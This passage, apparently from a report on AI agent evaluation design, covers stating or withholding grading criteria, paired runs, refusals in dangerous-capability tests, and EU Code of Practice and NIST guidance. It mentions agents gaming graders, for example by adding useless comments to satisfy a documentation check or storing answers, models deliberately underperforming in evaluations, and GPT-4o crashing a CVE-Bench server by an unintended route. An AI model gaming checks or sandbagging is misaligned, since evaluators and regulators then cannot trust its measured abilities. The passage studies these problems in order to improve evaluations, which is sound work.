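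Agent X gained far more tasks than chance would explain. But an agent that succeeds only some of the time will pass some tasks in one condition and fail them in the other by luck. The six tasks X lost probably reflect this, and if so, about six of its 36 gains do too. The missing criterion would then explain about 30 of X's 60 original failures. To identify them, the evaluator would have to run each task several times.

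Agent Y's score hardly changed, so not knowing the criterion was probably not its main problem, although a gain of up to 11 points would fit the data. The 48 tasks that Y failed both with and without the stated criterion are the best candidates for inability. The transcripts should show whether Y tried to meet the stated criterion and made mistakes, or misunderstood it, as some Kpelle villagers did even after Scribner's careful explanation. Y's tools may also have been faulty. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks.

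Agent Z did worse when it was told the criterion. It may have refused some of the tasks, or it may have tried to meet the criterion and done worse than it does by default. The transcripts should show which happened, and neither explanation would mean that Z had lacked information.

Rerunning only the failed tasks with the criterion stated saves money but misses any losses on tasks the agent originally passed. For agent Y, it would reveal the 12 gains and none of the 10 losses, so the score would appear to rise to 52% instead of 42%. Adding a criterion only where the agent failed is the same mistake, so evaluators should use the list to decide the new instructions before anyone sees the results.

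The two scores can also give an estimate of q, the chance that the agent works out the criterion. In the earlier formula, the score is b + qw(c − b) when the criterion is unstated and b + w(c − b) when it is stated. Subtracting b from each and dividing the first by the second gives

q = (unstated score − b) / (stated score − b)

The agent's willingness to act on the criterion, w, cancels out. If X meets the criterion by habit or luck 10% of the time, q is (40 − 10)/(70 − 10), or 0.5. This calculation treats all tasks as alike and assumes that stating the criterion doesn't change w or c. The answers from separate copies provide a rough check, since about half of them should name the criterion if q is 0.5.

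An evaluator can't tell from the score alone how often the agent tries and how often it succeeds when it tries. A score of 70% could come from an agent that always tries and succeeds 70% of the time, or from one that tries in 80% of runs and succeeds in 87.5% of those. Transcripts can help separate the two, and so can the fine-tuning methods that researchers use to bring out hidden abilities.

### Stating the criteria but hiding the tests

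Evaluators can state every requirement without revealing the data they will use to check it. In the earlier sorting example, the instructions would say that the function must return a sorted copy and leave the original list alone, but the twenty test lists would stay secret. For a numerical answer, the instructions would give the tolerance but not the correct value. NIST suggests adding tests with values the agent has not seen, which could catch a program that stores answers instead of computing them. NIST has also launched a programme that tests vision models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

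If the details of a criterion would give away part of the solution, the evaluator can state the criterion more generally. For TiGanEval's streaming task, the instructions could include "Close the connection however the reading ends" instead of listing the ways it can end.

NIST changed its own instructions for CVE-Bench after its search for cheating. The old instructions said an agent would fail if it looked up "additional vulnerability details" online. But NIST considered downloading the target's source code reasonable, as human researchers often do this, so an agent that took the ban literally would have given up a legitimate method. The new rules allow the download but still forbid looking up exploit code or detailed analyses. They also state that an agent fails if it brings the server down without using the specified weakness, as GPT-4o had done. NIST's principle is to state "all and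 only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce", and it leaves out hints about the solution.

### Gaming, realism and refusal

An agent that knows the exact criteria may satisfy them literally and still do poor work. If the instructions mention documentation, for example, it might add a useless comment to every function, and a grader that only counts comments would reward this. Hiding the criteria prevents the problem only if the agent fails to guess them, and reinforcement learning gives models practice at guessing. It would be better to state the real requirement, that a new developer can use each function without reading its code, and to make the grader test for that.

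Evaluators also have to enforce the rules they state. NIST suggests reviewing transcripts and discarding runs that break a rule if violations are rare, or adding a judge that automatically fails those runs if violations are common. The paired runs can also expose gaming. If the score rises when the criterion is stated, but experts who don't know which version they are reading see no improvement in the work, the agent has probably learned to please the grader.

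Real users seldom write complete instructions, so leaving the criteria unstated is closer to ordinary use. This is a good reason to report scores both with and without the criteria stated. A long list of criteria may also make the task look like a test. To reduce this risk, an evaluator can present them as "acceptance criteria", a list of conditions the finished work must meet, which often comes with requests for software.

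In tests of dangerous abilities, stating the goal may lead the model to refuse. A vaguer request might avoid this, but it hides the criterion again, so the model may do the harmless part of the work and miss the part the evaluator wanted to measure. The best solution is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which developers have not trained to refuse, though outside evaluators don't always have access to one.

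An evaluator who has only the public version should count refusals separately from other failures. Suppose agent Z failed 75 of 100 tasks with the criterion stated, and 30 of those failures were refusals. If Z had attempted those 30 tasks, its score could have been between 25% and 55%. If the threshold for concern is 50%, the evaluator can't conclude that Z is below it.

### What the EU and NIST ask for

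The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, is for developers of the most advanced models. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting said they assumed this meant about 5 to 15 companies. The Code is voluntary, and developers may comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which is a strong incentive to sign. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

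The Code requires developers to minimise the risk that evaluations elicit too little of a model's ability or that the model deliberately underperforms. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant misusers could manage, and they must test the model with software and tools that match those people are expected to use with it. If the misuser is a skilled attacker who knows the goal, matching them implies stating the goal in the instructions, though the Code does not make this explicit.

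The Code also requires that evaluation teams have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also have enough engineering support to find and fix bugs and refusals that might artificially lower the estimates. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation.

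Developers must give the EU's AI Office a description of the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and a comparison with human results where these exist. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official could compare the inputs with the scoring rules and notice a requirement that the inputs leave out. But if one task in ten has a hidden criterion, five random samples will contain none of those tasks 59% of the time.

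Neither the Code's appendix on model evaluations nor its list of what developers must report about them calls for telling the model the grading criteria or reporting which ones were withheld. The Code does require results to be free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. A hidden criterion could violate that requirement, but developers would have to infer this themselves.

In its voluntary advice on cheating, NIST comes closer to asking for disclosure. An evaluator who follows the advice will state the rules of conduct and, as in CVE-Bench, some of the conditions for success. But the advice is mainly about shortcuts, and an evaluator could follow it and still fail agents for choosing the wrong function name. NIST also encourages evaluators to share transcripts, or at least their settings and review methods, which could help outsiders find omissions, but it does not ask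 them to report the criteria they withheld.

NIST has also drafted more general guidance on automated benchmarks, and invited comments on it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). The guide suggests refining instructions to reduce ambiguity, and says that evaluators should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

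Evaluators should make these changes on one set of tasks, typically 70% to 80% of the total, and report the final score on the rest. A reader of the records could then see how much the clearer instructions had helped. The guide doesn't cover evaluations of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. It doesn't recommend that evaluators give the model the grading criteria or report any criteria they withhold.

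NIST announced its newest draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and the draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra help a person gets from AI, such as laboratory advice a model gives a novice. "SI" presumably stands for superintelligence.

An evaluator who has already listed everything the grader checks could report the withheld criteria with little extra work. They could publish, alongside the score, each item the instructions left out and the reason for leaving it out. If the test cases are secret, the list can name each requirement without revealing how the grader tests it.
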